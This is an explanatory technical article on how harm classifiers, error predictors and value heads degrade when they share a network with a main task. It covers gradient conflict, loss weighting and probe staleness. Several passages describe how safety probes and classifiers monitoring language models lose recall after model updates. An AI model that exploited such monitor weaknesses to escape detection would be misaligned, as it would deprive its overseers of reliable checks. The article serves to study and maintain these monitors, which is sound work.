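# How Safety and Uncertainty Heads Degrade When Trained Jointly with the Main Task

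## Heads, shared networks and the ways to train them

A neural network that does one main job can also have small extra outputs, called heads. A language model mainly predicts the next piece of text, but a head attached to it can estimate whether a user's request is harmful, or how likely the model's own answer is to be wrong. A head adds little computation, because the network has already turned the text into numbers and the head only has to process those numbers. Using a second model to screen requests and answers takes far more. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, puts the extra computation at roughly 25% when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku screens the traffic of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another Anthropic model.

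A head that shares a network with the main task takes as input activations that serve that task. Training for the main task keeps changing these activations, which can make the head worse. Training the head can also make the main task worse. Studies often mix these two effects, although they have different causes and remedies.

### One backbone, two losses

The layers that several outputs share form the backbone. For an input x, a backbone with weights θ produces a hidden state h at each position in the text: a list of numbers, often thousands long, also known as features. A head is a small function with its own weights φ, frequently a single linear layer, that turns h into one prediction. In joint training, one sum covers both jobs:

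L(θ, φ) = L_main(θ) + λ · L_aux(θ, φ)

L_main is the main task loss, such as the error in predicting text. L_aux is the auxiliary loss, which measures the head's mistakes, and the loss weight λ sets how much those mistakes count. Each training step then moves the weights a small distance η downhill:

θ ← θ − η (∇L_main + λ ∇L_aux), with gradients taken in θ

φ ← φ − η λ ∇L_aux, with the gradient taken in φ

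Only the auxiliary loss updates the head's weights, but both the auxiliary and main-task losses update the backbone, through the sum of their gradients. When these gradients point in opposing directions (gradient conflict), a step that lowers one loss can raise the other.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) uses this form, adding the weighted loss of some linear heads to a language model's ordinary loss. Reinforcement learning, where a model tries things and receives a numerical reward, has a similar method. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a weighted value loss to the loss of the policy (the part that chooses actions) and subtracts a bonus for varied behavior. Bista warns that if the value loss dominates, the shared features may suit value prediction but serve the policy poorly, and if the policy loss dominates, the value estimates may become inaccurate.

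### Three heads on one model

Suppose an assistant built on a language model has three heads: a harm classifier, an error predictor and a value head.

The harm classifier outputs the probability that a request is harmful. Its labels come from people or from other models. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs on about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get help with biological weapons. Claude 3.5 models wrote all of the prompts, following a written list of permitted and restricted content. The operator can use the classifier's output to block a request or to pass it to a check that uses more compute.

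The error predictor outputs the probability that the assistant's answer is wrong. Developers get the labels by running the assistant on questions with known answers and grading its answers. A high output might lead the assistant to decline to answer or send the question to a person.

The value head estimates how much reward the model will collect from this point on. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its usual form, V = w·h + b, which is trained by squared error against the rewards that followed. Training uses this estimate as a baseline. If the head predicts 0.6 and the answer earns 1, the answer did 0.4 better than expected, and the update makes that answer more likely.

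Some of these labels change as the model trains. Whether a request is harmful depends on its text, so that label stays the same, but whether the answer is wrong and how much reward it will earn depend on the current model. That is why common methods update the value estimator on new returns after every batch, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains.

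The error predictor and the value head are also closely related. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward before answering is the probability of being right, so the two outputs should add up to 1. There is some reason to think the features can support both, because *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) recovered value-relevant information from a policy's internal states across several domains and model sizes.

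### Five arrangements

Joint training, with both losses updating the backbone, is only one way to give the assistant these outputs.

A stop-gradient passes h to the head but blocks the head's gradient from flowing back into the shared network, so the auxiliary loss updates φ but not θ. *ADAPT* (2026), a system that steers a simulated robot through dark factories using sound and depth sensing, trains its value head this way. A separate value network would have duplicated a compute-heavy backbone, and a value head without the stop-gradient could have distorted the features the robot uses to steer. The main loss still changes the backbone during training, so the head has to keep adapting to those changes.

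A developer trains a probe after the main model is finished, by freezing the model, running labeled texts through it and fitting a small classifier to the hidden states. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) applies linear probes to activations that the model already computes while writing its answer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has put misuse probes into user-facing versions of its Gemini model, and that pairing probes with prompted classifiers (language models instructed to judge a text) gave the best accuracy while using little compute.

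A classifier can learn more when it has its own copy of the model's last layers. Cunningham and colleagues ran the early layers once and fed their output to both the original last layers, which wrote the assistant's answer, and a retrained copy, which judged the request. They decided against training the main model itself to classify because doing so could have side effects on its performance, would leave less freedom to patch it, and would further complicate an already complicated training process.

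A separate monitor has its own weights throughout and sees only the main model's inputs or outputs.

| Arrangement | Shares features with the main model? | Its loss changes the main model? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | Yes | Yes |
| Head behind a stop-gradient | Yes | No |
| Probe on a frozen model | Yes | No |
| Retrained copy of the last layers | Yes, up to the branch | No |
| Separate monitor | No | No |

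When the classifier shares features with the main model, later training of the main model can degrade the classifier. A separate monitor avoids this problem, but a retrained assistant may still write texts unlike any in the monitor's training data. The right-hand column also needs a qualification. A value head behind a stop-gradient sends no gradient into the backbone, but a bad one can still harm the main task because the policy's updates use its predictions as a baseline.

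### Measuring a head

A head can be good in two separate senses, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means stated probabilities match frequencies. If the error predictor gives 100 answers a 20% chance of being wrong, about 20 should be wrong. Discrimination means ranking positive cases above negative ones. A harm classifier that gives every harmful request 0.51 and every harmless one 0.50 discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated.

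Expected calibration error (ECE) is computed by sorting predictions into bins and averaging the gap between the mean stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin, weighted by bin size. If half the predictions are 0.9 and come true 80% of the time, and half are 0.1 and come true 10% of the time, ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A prediction of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating the true probability gives the best expected score.

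AUROC measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. If two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the harmful request scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is closer to what an operator experiences. It is the share of harmful requests caught at a threshold that flags a chosen share of harmless ones. If the threshold flags 10 of 1,000 harmless requests and catches 140 of 200 harmful ones, recall is 70% at a 1% false-positive rate.

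No single metric is enough to evaluate a classifier. If 10% of requests are harmful and the classifier outputs 0.1 every time, its ECE is zero but its AUROC is 0.5, so it is calibrated but can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. AUROC can also mislead, because it averages over false-positive rates that no operator would tolerate. Even a 1% rate means 10,000 false alarms per million harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues therefore used a variant that concentrates on false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. Standard AUROC can hide a large loss of recall at such rates. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) applied unchanged harm probes to models after routine updates and found a median loss of only 0.024 in AUROC, but 10 percentage points in recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

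A fixed threshold can also cause errors, even when the scores still rank inputs well. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, as *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) points out, while accuracy at a threshold also depends on their values. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) further trained chat models on harmless data and reapplied the original harm probes at the last position before the answer begins. AUROC never fell below 0.981, but in the models whose refusals had weakened, the old threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests.

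### Four ways to fail

The main loss may simply outweigh the head's. Dingeto trained a small language model, Pythia-160M, with heads that had to tell which of 64 common words had appeared in the recent text. With a loss weight of 1, fresh probes on the finished model reached an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.97. At 0.3 they reached only 0.79 to 0.81, about what a model trained without any heads gives (0.77 to 0.80). But λ was not the whole story. When Dingeto rebalanced the auxiliary loss so that rare words counted for more, a weight of 0.1 was enough for 0.97 to 0.99. What competes with the main loss is the gradient after weighting, and the design of the auxiliary loss affects that as much as λ does. (Methods for setting λ automatically start from this problem.)

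Further training may instead move the features that a fixed head relies on. Suppose it turns every hidden state h into Ah, where A is an invertible matrix. A fixed head with weights w then computes w·(Ah) instead of w·h, and its output may be nonsense. The information is still there, because a head with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw would give exactly the old scores. This problem, staleness, can develop quickly. Dingeto's fixed probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, and a linear map plus a shift, fitted without any labels, restored them in all nine cases tried. Features can also move without making a head much worse. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a harm probe kept a similar AUROC on two successor models although the direction it reads had rotated by up to 35 degrees.

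The problem is worse if the backbone discards the information. If it maps a harmful and a harmless request to the same hidden state, no head of any size can separate them. In information theory, this is H(Y | x) ≤ H(Y | h), meaning that uncertainty about a label Y is at least as high given the hidden state h as given the original input x. The main loss does not train the backbone to keep information that the main task does not need. After Dingeto removed the word heads and continued training on the language loss alone, the AUROC of newly fitted probes dropped from 0.98 to 0.83 within 250 steps and to 0.79 by step 2,000.

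A head can also fail independently of the main task, because its own loss rewards a constant answer. If 1% of cases are positive, answering 0.01 every time gives an average cross-entropy (the usual classification loss) of 0.056, against 0.693 for answering 0.5. The head can therefore remove 92% of its initial loss without using the input. Dingeto observed this failure with 512 target words, most of them rare. The head scored well by always predicting "absent", and fresh probes showed that training had made nothing readable. Giving rare positives more weight restored AUROC to 0.97 to 0.99, but such weighting distorts calibration. With positives weighted 99 to 1, the best output for a case with a true probability of 1% is 0.5, so the output needs correcting before it is used as a probability.

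### What a fresh head can tell

A head can get worse because the backbone's features have moved or because the backbone has lost the information the head needs. To tell which, one can freeze the final backbone, train a new head on it, and test on examples that neither head has seen. The test compares the scores of the original head on the original backbone, the original head on the final backbone, and the new head on the final backbone. If the new head recovers the original score, the features moved but the information survived. If its score stays low, refitting the head won't help, and the backbone itself needs training.

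Duan found that the information used by the probes had mostly moved within the model rather than disappeared. In 42 cases, retrained probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the performance that the fixed probes had lost. Dingeto got the opposite result by training a model to make its hidden states resemble reconstructions of themselves, after which even newly trained probes were less accurate.

A fresh head may also recover only part of the loss. The unrecovered part is not necessarily lost information, because a fresh probe has limited capacity and limited data. A low score may mean only that the information is no longer linear, or that there were too few examples to find it. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, used probes to read which task a prompt had paired with a given name. They list the probes' capacity and a training set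 of only 20 examples per class among the reasons one of their comparisons could not measure the information itself.

As Cao and colleagues note, a high score from a refitted probe also shows only that the information is present somewhere, not whether the original readout still works. An operator running the old head needs to know whether that readout still works.

Joint training leaves no model from before the head was added, so the useful control is a separate model trained without the head. If new heads perform equally well on both backbones, the auxiliary loss added nothing that a probe can read. This suggests that the main loss outweighed the auxiliary loss, or that a constant output was enough to satisfy the auxiliary loss. If a new head outperforms the jointly trained one on the same backbone, the backbone contains the information and the jointly trained head has failed to use it.

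The error predictor and the value head need new labels as well as new weights. If an assistant has learned arithmetic since its answers were last graded, a new head trained on the old grades would learn to predict errors the assistant no longer makes.

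## How the main loss pulls on shared features, and what loss weights can do

### One step on the main loss

Suppose the backbone takes one training step on the main loss alone. Let g be the gradient of L_main in the shared weights θ, and a the gradient of L_aux in the same weights. The step moves θ by −ηg. For a small step, a loss changes by the inner product of its gradient with that movement, so

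L_aux(θ − ηg) − L_aux(θ) = −η⟨g, a⟩ + O(η²)

The inner product ⟨g, a⟩ equals ‖g‖‖a‖ times the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If it is positive, a step that makes the assistant better at predicting text also lowers its harm classifier's loss. If it is negative, the step makes the classifier worse. If the gradients are at right angles, only the O(η²) term is left. That term is tiny for one step, but near a minimum of the auxiliary loss almost any movement raises that loss, so the increases can add up over thousands of steps unrelated to the classifier.

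In joint training the step is −η(g + λa), and to first order the two losses change by

L_aux: −η(⟨g, a⟩ + λ‖a‖²)

L_main: −η(‖g‖² + λ⟨g, a⟩)

*TME-ContextNet* (2026), a system that outlines and classifies cell nuclei, uses the L_main line to explain when an auxiliary task helps. Together the lines give the range of λ in which both losses fall. Suppose the main gradient is ten times as long as the auxiliary one and the cosine between them is −0.2. The auxiliary loss then falls only if λ is above 2, and the main loss falls only if λ is below 50. With λ = 1, the harm classifier gets worse on that step, even though its loss is part of the sum. The range narrows as the cosine approaches −1, where it vanishes.

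Real tasks show both signs. *FISHER* (2026) compared the gradients of classification and segmentation in a system that recognizes fish species, and the results suggest that learning to name rare species can disturb the features that segmentation uses. In *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found that auxiliary tasks helped in chess. They trained the language model Qwen3-14B to pick the best move, and adding examples about legal moves and resulting positions raised its accuracy from 20.6% to 22.6%. Tripling the number of best-move examples instead gave 22.2%. These auxiliary tasks used the model's ordinary text output, not separate heads. Joint training therefore doesn't have to hurt, and the sign of the inner product is worth measuring.

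### Where joint training settles

Joint training settles where the gradient of the summed loss is zero. For the shared weights, this means

g + λa = 0, or a = −g/λ

The gradients there point in opposite directions and cancel. The auxiliary gradient is zero only if the main gradient is zero too, which requires one setting of the backbone to suit both tasks. Otherwise, a further change to the backbone would lower the auxiliary loss. Only the auxiliary loss trains the head's own weights φ, so they settle where no small change to the head would lower that loss. The remaining shortfall comes from the features, and training the same head for longer won't remove it.

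A backbone with a single weight is enough to see this. Let

L_main = (θ − 1)² and L_aux = (θ + 1)²

The main task is best at θ = 1 and the auxiliary task at θ = −1. Setting the derivative of L_main + λL_aux to zero gives 2(θ − 1) + 2λ(θ + 1) = 0, so

θ = (1 − λ)/(1 + λ)

With λ = 0.1, θ is about 0.82 and the main loss is 0.03. The auxiliary loss is 3.31, not far below the 4 it would be if we trained on the main loss alone. With λ = 1, θ is 0 and both losses are 1. With λ = 10, the main loss is 3.31 and the auxiliary loss is 0.03.

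Changing λ only trades one loss for the other. At each of these solutions the square roots of the two losses add up to 2, so the solutions all lie on one curve. They are Pareto optimal, meaning that neither loss can be lowered without raising the other. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, point out that when the losses are convex (bowl-shaped, as here), every point on the curve can be reached with some set of fixed weights. No algorithm can then beat well-chosen fixed weights trained to convergence. Neural networks' losses are not convex, so it takes experiments to find out whether another algorithm can beat fixed weights.

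### Room for both tasks

The conflict in this example comes from forcing two tasks to share one number. Give the backbone two weights and let each task use its own:

L_main = (θ₁ − 1)² and L_aux = (θ₂ + 1)²

The optimum is now θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −1, where both losses are zero for any positive λ. The gradients are always at right angles, so a step on the main loss leaves the auxiliary loss unchanged. λ now affects only the speed of learning. Under plain gradient descent, θ₂ learns at a tenth of the rate with λ = 0.1 as with λ = 1, so a short training run could still end with a poor head.

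Extra capacity helps in practice too. Xin and colleagues trained translation models from English into French and Chinese, and compared a model of 120 million parameters with deeper ones of up to 187 million. The larger models achieved a better trade-off between the two languages, whatever their relative importance. *Deep Auxiliary Learning via Bilevel Feature Optimization for Label-Efficient Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) reports the effect of reducing capacity. Its system for outlining parts of the eye has a separate branch for the auxiliary task, and merging that branch into the shared encoder made performance on the main task significantly worse.

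A large language model has thousands of features at each position, which is probably enough room for one harm score, but a head can't use that spare capacity until some loss trains the model to put the right information there.

### Why a fixed λ does not fix the balance

A developer sets λ, but the balance between the auxiliary and main losses in the backbone is λ‖a‖/‖g‖, which depends on gradient lengths that change throughout training. If the auxiliary gradient a shrinks to a tenth of its initial length while the main gradient g stays the same, a weight of 1 has the effect that 0.1 had at the start. The same is true of the value-loss coefficient in PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and of the loss weight for a probe trained along with a model.

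*FoAViS* (Hassler, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. Its vision system looks at an image through a few successive glimpses. The main task is to classify the image or label its regions, while a policy head, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses where to look next. The system normally has a stop-gradient between the policy head and the shared layers. Removing it lowered main-task performance on all four datasets.

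The policy gradient had become very uneven in size. In the shared layers, it was less than a tenth as large as the task gradient on 30–50% of training batches, and more than ten times as large on 2–18%, reaching 140 times in the worst batch. The researchers traced this to the policy becoming nearly certain. When one location has almost all the probability, choosing it produces almost no gradient, but the rare choice of another location produces a large one. The head also amplified these bursts more as training went on. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, its amplification factor grew about 170-fold between the first and last epochs (passes through the training data).

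A smaller λ does little against growth like that. Hassler and colleagues cut λ from 0.1 to 0.01 on ADE20K, a set of images with labeled regions. The run kept up with the stop-gradient version for about eight epochs and then fell behind. At epoch 32 it scored 11.5, compared with 17.4 for the stop-gradient version, on a measure of how well predicted regions overlap the true ones. This was a single run, and a small enough λ would behave like a stop-gradient.

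Keeping the policy from becoming so certain gave much better results, whether through a smaller head or a bonus that held its randomness near a target. Both changes restored full accuracy on ImageNet and recovered 80–92% of the loss on the two segmentation datasets. The policy gradient still reached the shared layers, and on many batches it was larger than before, but it arrived steadily instead of in bursts. Before these changes, the typical cosine between the policy and task gradients was close to zero, so opposing directions don't explain the damage well. The bursts are the more likely cause, though it is still unknown which of their properties does the harm.

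Gradient clipping, a standard safeguard, also changes the balance, because it shortens the whole step whenever the combined gradient exceeds a limit. Suppose the limit is 1, the main gradient has length 1, and the weighted auxiliary gradient has length 10 and is at right angles to it. Clipping shrinks the main part of the step to about 0.1 and the auxiliary part to almost 1. Halving λ raises the main part only to about 0.2 and lowers the auxiliary part only to about 0.98. In an earlier set of Hassler and colleagues' ImageNet runs, accuracy without the stop-gradient was 23.1% with clipping off and 24.4% with it on, compared with 49.0% with the stop-gradient.

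The effect of a loss weight λ also depends on the optimizer. Adam, the usual choice for large networks, keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square, and moves the weight by −η·m/√v. Multiplying a loss by λ multiplies both m and √v by λ, so λ cancels. Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, derived this for a head's own weights and confirmed it by experiment. λ cancels only if it is constant, and it does not cancel under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Nor does it cancel in the backbone, where the gradient is g + λa, because λ multiplies only a.

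A developer who sees a weak harm classifier and raises λ from 0.1 to 1 under Adam therefore gives the classifier more influence over the backbone, but doesn't make the head learn faster. A small λ doesn't guarantee a small influence, because where a backbone weight receives gradient only from the auxiliary loss, Adam takes steps of the same size whatever λ is. (In the example with two weights, θ₂ would no longer learn more slowly.) *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) notes that scaling a task's gradients has no effect if every task has its own Adam optimizer, and scales the tasks' learning rates instead.

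### What λ does behind a stop-gradient

If a stop-gradient blocks the head's gradient from reaching the backbone, the loss weight λ affects only the update to the head's own parameters, φ ← φ − ηλ∇L_aux. With SGD, λ scales the head's learning rate, and with Adam it largely cancels out. No value of λ can make the backbone keep information the head needs, for example to predict errors.

Clipping the gradients of the backbone and the head together leaves one small link between them, because a large head gradient then shortens the backbone's step too. Clipping them separately removes this link.

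### Uncertainty weighting, GradNorm and PCGrad

Searching for a good λ by hand means training the network many times, so researchers looked for ways to set the weights during a single run. Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, trained one network to label street scenes and estimate distances in them. The results depended heavily on the weights, and the best weights depended on things as arbitrary as whether distances were in meters or centimeters. Their method, uncertainty weighting, gives each task a noise level σ and learns it along with the network. For two regression tasks the total loss is

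L₁/(2σ₁²) + L₂/(2σ₂²) + log σ₁ + log σ₂

Raising σ₁ reduces the weight on L₁, and the logarithm keeps σ₁ from growing without limit. Setting the derivative with respect to σ₁ to zero gives σ₁² = L₁, so the weight settles at 1/(2L₁). As Elich and colleagues observe, this amounts to dividing each loss by its own current value, which makes the units irrelevant. But the weight then depends on the loss's size, not on how important the head is, so a harm classifier with noisy labels would keep a high loss and get a low weight.

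Uncertainty weighting can also be unstable. With σ fully adjusted at every step, the total loss in the one-weight example is log|θ² − 1| plus a constant, which falls without limit as θ nears either 1 or −1. Training therefore drives whichever loss starts lower to zero, even if the initial difference is small. Starting from θ = 0.1, for example, training moves θ to 1, where the main loss is zero and the auxiliary loss has risen to 4.

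Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, saw a related problem in their experiments, where uncertainty weighting raised the weights too far and too fast as the losses fell. GradNorm adjusts the sizes of the gradients instead:

1. Measure the length of each task's weighted gradient, usually in the last shared layer, and take the average over the tasks.
2. Divide each task's loss by its starting value, and divide that ratio by the average ratio. The result, r, is above 1 for tasks that are learning slowly.
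3. Give each task a target length, equal to the average length times r^α. The developer chooses α, and α = 0 makes all the targets equal.
4. Move the weights so that the gradients get closer to their targets, then rescale the weights so that they add up to the number of tasks.

Suppose the main gradient has length 9 and the head's has length 1, so the average is 5. The main loss is at 40% of its starting value and the head's is at 60%, so r is 0.8 and 1.2 respectively. With α = 1, the target lengths are 4 and 6, so GradNorm lowers the main task's weight and raises the head's. This is desirable if the head is learning slowly because the main task dominates, but if the cause is noisy labels, GradNorm shifts the backbone toward a task that can't improve much.

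Chen and colleagues tested GradNorm on three indoor-scene tasks, and it beat equal weights on all of them. They also trained a network with weights fixed at their averages from a GradNorm run, and it did slightly better than GradNorm on two of the three tasks. The benefit seems to have come mostly from finding good weights, and less from changing them during training.

PCGrad works on the directions of the gradients. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, argued that conflict alone does little harm, but becomes damaging when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply. PCGrad first checks whether two gradients have a negative cosine. If they do, it removes from each the part that opposes the other, using the original gradients:

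g′ = g − (⟨g, a⟩/‖a‖²)a

a′ = a − (⟨g, a⟩/‖g‖²)g

PCGrad then adds g′ and a′. If the gradients don't conflict, it leaves them unchanged. For example, if g = (1, 0) and a = (−1, 1), their plain sum is (0, 1), which doesn't reduce the main loss to first order. PCGrad turns g into g′ = (0.5, 0.5) and a into a′ = (0, 1), and their sum, (0.5, 1.5), lowers both losses.

Yu and colleagues reported large gains, including more than 30 percentage points on a set of robot-control tasks. But *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proved that the result of this "surgery" is still a weighted sum of the original gradients. In the example, (0.5, 1.5) is 2g + 1.5a, the same direction as an ordinary step with λ = 0.75. PCGrad also stops wherever two gradients are exactly opposed. In the one-weight example, the gradients are opposed everywhere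 between −1 and 1, so a network starting at θ = 0.5 would stay there, with a main loss of 0.25 and an auxiliary loss of 2.25. Yu and colleagues expect the noise in real training batches to prevent this.

### How well tuned fixed weights do

Later studies tested the simple method as carefully as the new ones. Kurin and colleagues added up the losses with equal weights and used standard ways to limit overfitting (regularization). No specialized method consistently beat this on image tasks or simulated robot control. On a face dataset with 40 tasks, PCGrad, one of the specialized methods, took about 35 times as long per epoch as the simple method.

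Xin and colleagues tuned fixed weights for translation and compared them with GradNorm, PCGrad and other methods. The specialized methods reached the same trade-off curve as fixed weights, and in most runs the weights they chose barely changed during training. Testing only three learning rates, as is common, made results vary six to seven times as much as changing the random seed did. This could explain the gains in earlier papers, since a new method could seem better just because its baseline had a poor learning rate.

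Elich and colleagues questioned the idea behind PCGrad. They compared gradient directions between tasks and between examples of a single task, and found no consistent sign that conflict was worse between tasks. Gradient lengths did differ more between tasks. Loss weights can correct a difference in length, but they can't change the angle between two gradients.

In *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three sets of driving and indoor scenes. The table gives the average percentage drop in performance compared with training a separate network for each task. A negative number means that sharing a network helped.

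| Method | NuScenes | CityScapes | NYUv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.14 | 10.62 | 0.97 |
| Uncertainty weighting | 0.95 | 5.69 | −3.06 |
| GradNorm | 1.07 | 12.11 | 0.96 |
| PCGrad | 4.41 | 10.07 | −1.04 |
| Best fixed weights from 20 trials | −0.44 | −1.42 | −6.73 |

The fixed weights had an advantage because they were the best of 20 attempts. The search also needs a lot of compute, since a single run on NuScenes takes 156 hours. Yang and colleagues' own method, AutoScale, spends the first fifth of a run estimating good weights and then keeps them fixed. Its best version scored −0.37, −0.03 and −5.67, close to the full search on two of the datasets. Searching on a smaller model may also save compute, because *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) found that the best weights stayed fairly consistent across network depths and widths.

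More recent evidence supports this. *MAC* (2026), a benchmark for predicting online conversions such as purchases, tested PCGrad and a method that sets weights by gradient similarity. Both gave small gains on weak architectures and slightly hurt strong ones.

There is therefore a good case for tuning a fixed λ before trying anything more complicated, at least for translation and vision. The case is weaker for a small harm classifier on a large language model, which none of these comparisons included. Averages over tasks also don't show a classifier's recall at a low false-positive rate. Equal weights did badly on CityScapes, so a fixed λ still needs tuning.

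### An extra head on a robot policy

In some systems a stop-gradient makes far more difference than λ. In *Wiring Matters*, An, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a head to a robot policy built on a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters. The policy turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The head predicts where the gripper will next touch something, using labels generated automatically by a physics simulator. They tested the policy on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks.

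The policy succeeded in 93.1% of trials without the head. Success fell to 85.5% when the head's gradient flowed into the backbone. It rose to 96.2% when a stop-gradient blocked that flow and the head's internal features were fed back to the part of the policy that produces movements. With the stop-gradient in place, changing λ made little difference.

Success fell from 90.6% to 62.0% on tasks where the robot has to work out which goal the instruction describes, but rose from 98.0% to 100% on tasks that mainly test object recognition. An and colleagues conclude that the head's gradient weakened the backbone's pretrained ability to connect instructions to visual input.

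Each result in this comparison comes from only one random seed, and the 85.5% comes from a preliminary configuration of the same pipeline. The stop-gradient alone also doesn't explain the 96.2%. The researchers tried two ways of feeding the features back through connections that started at zero. These connections stayed weak throughout training, and the policies reached only 93.6% and 93.8%, barely above the policy without a head. Most of the gain came from starting the connections at random values, so the policy learned to use the head's features from the beginning.

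The drop to 85.5% measures harm to the policy. Across the variants, the head's predictions landed within a few pixels of the true contact points, so a developer who checked only the head's accuracy would have missed that harm.

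## Value heads that share a network with a policy

A value head differs from the contact-point head on that robot policy in one important way: the main task's own updates use its predictions.

### What the value head does

An actor-critic method trains two functions together. The policy, or actor, assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in state s. The value function, or critic, supplies the baseline V(s). Each policy update is weighted by the advantage, which is the return (the total reward from s onward) minus this baseline. A negative advantage makes the chosen action less likely.

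Suppose a model solves 90% of problems of some kind and earns 1 for a solution and 0 for a failure. Without a critic, every success gets a weight of 1 and every failure gets 0. With a critic that outputs 0.9, successes get 0.1 and failures get −0.9. The average squared weight falls from 0.9 to 0.09, so the updates are much less noisy. Their average direction stays the same, because an estimate that does not depend on the action adds nothing to the expected gradient:

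Σₐ π(a|s) · ∇log π(a|s) · V(s) = V(s) · ∇Σₐ π(a|s) = V(s) · ∇1 = 0

By this argument, a bad critic makes the policy's updates noisier without biasing them. But many methods also use the critic's estimates of later states in place of some of the actual rewards. The usual way to do this is generalized advantage estimation (GAE):

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Âₜ = δₜ + γκδₜ₊₁ + (γκ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ discounts later rewards. The number κ is usually written λ, but λ is already the loss weight. With κ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving the return minus V(sₜ), but with κ below 1, the critic's errors about later states can push the policy in the wrong direction.

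### PPO's combined loss

Schulman and colleagues introduced PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) in 2017. It limits how far one batch of experience can change the policy. Let ρₜ be the new probability of the action taken at step t, divided by its probability when the system collected the data. PPO maximizes

L_clip = E[min(ρₜÂₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Âₜ)]

The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, raising an action's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain. The critic minimizes its squared error against a target computed from the observed rewards:

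L_value = E[½(V(sₜ) − V_target)²]

When the policy and the value head share a backbone, PPO minimizes one sum:

L = −L_clip + c_v · L_value − c_s · S

S is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its actions are, and c_s sets the bonus for keeping it high. The value coefficient c_v is the same as the loss weight λ and has the same limits. Its suitable value also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the squared error by 100, so a coefficient that suits one game can be far too large for another unless the developer rescales the rewards.

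Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) point out in *Phasic Policy Gradient* that summing the losses also forces the policy and value function to be trained on the same data for the same number of passes, whatever the value of c_v. This is a drawback because value training often tolerates many more passes than policy training.

### Early experiments on sharing

One of the best-known comparisons of shared and separate networks favored sharing. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) tested both designs for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing itself. Sharing one network between the policy and value heads made move prediction slightly less accurate, but it reduced the value error and raised playing strength by around 600 Elo points, a gap at which the stronger player should score about 97%. They attributed this partly to more efficient computation and partly to features that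 had to serve both purposes. However, AlphaGo Zero's policy learned to match move probabilities from a search through possible continuations, which are much less noisy targets than the advantages PPO uses.

Cobbe and colleagues found that simply giving the policy and the critic separate networks made PPO much worse on Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games with automatically generated levels. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, say those runs made no progress at all on many of the games. They argue that the policy gradient is too sparse and noisy to train a network to interpret images, and that the value loss supplies a denser signal. On this explanation, training the value head in a shared network also produced features the policy needed. Cobbe and colleagues note that separate networks often work fine when the input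 is simpler than an image.

Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) tries to keep those features while reducing the interference. It alternates between two phases:

1. In the policy phase, PPO trains a policy network and a separate value network, each on its own loss.
2. After 32 rounds of this, the auxiliary phase trains an extra value head on the policy network, with gradients flowing into the whole network. A penalty on changes in the action probabilities keeps the policy close to what it was before the phase began.

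The loss in the auxiliary phase is

L_joint = ½E[(V_extra(sₜ) − V_target)²] + β · E[KL(π_old, π)]

KL measures how far the new action probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The extra head is there only to shape the policy's features, since the separate value network supplies the advantages.

PPG learned faster than PPO on nearly every game, even though the PPO baseline already used a near-optimal value coefficient and number of passes. Reduced interference may not explain the whole gain, because PPG also trains the value function for longer. PPO did best with three passes through each batch, while PPG's policy needed only one. Cobbe and colleagues infer that PPO's extra passes had mostly been helping an undertrained value function. Running the auxiliary phase more often lowered performance even with the penalty in place, which is more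 direct evidence of interference.

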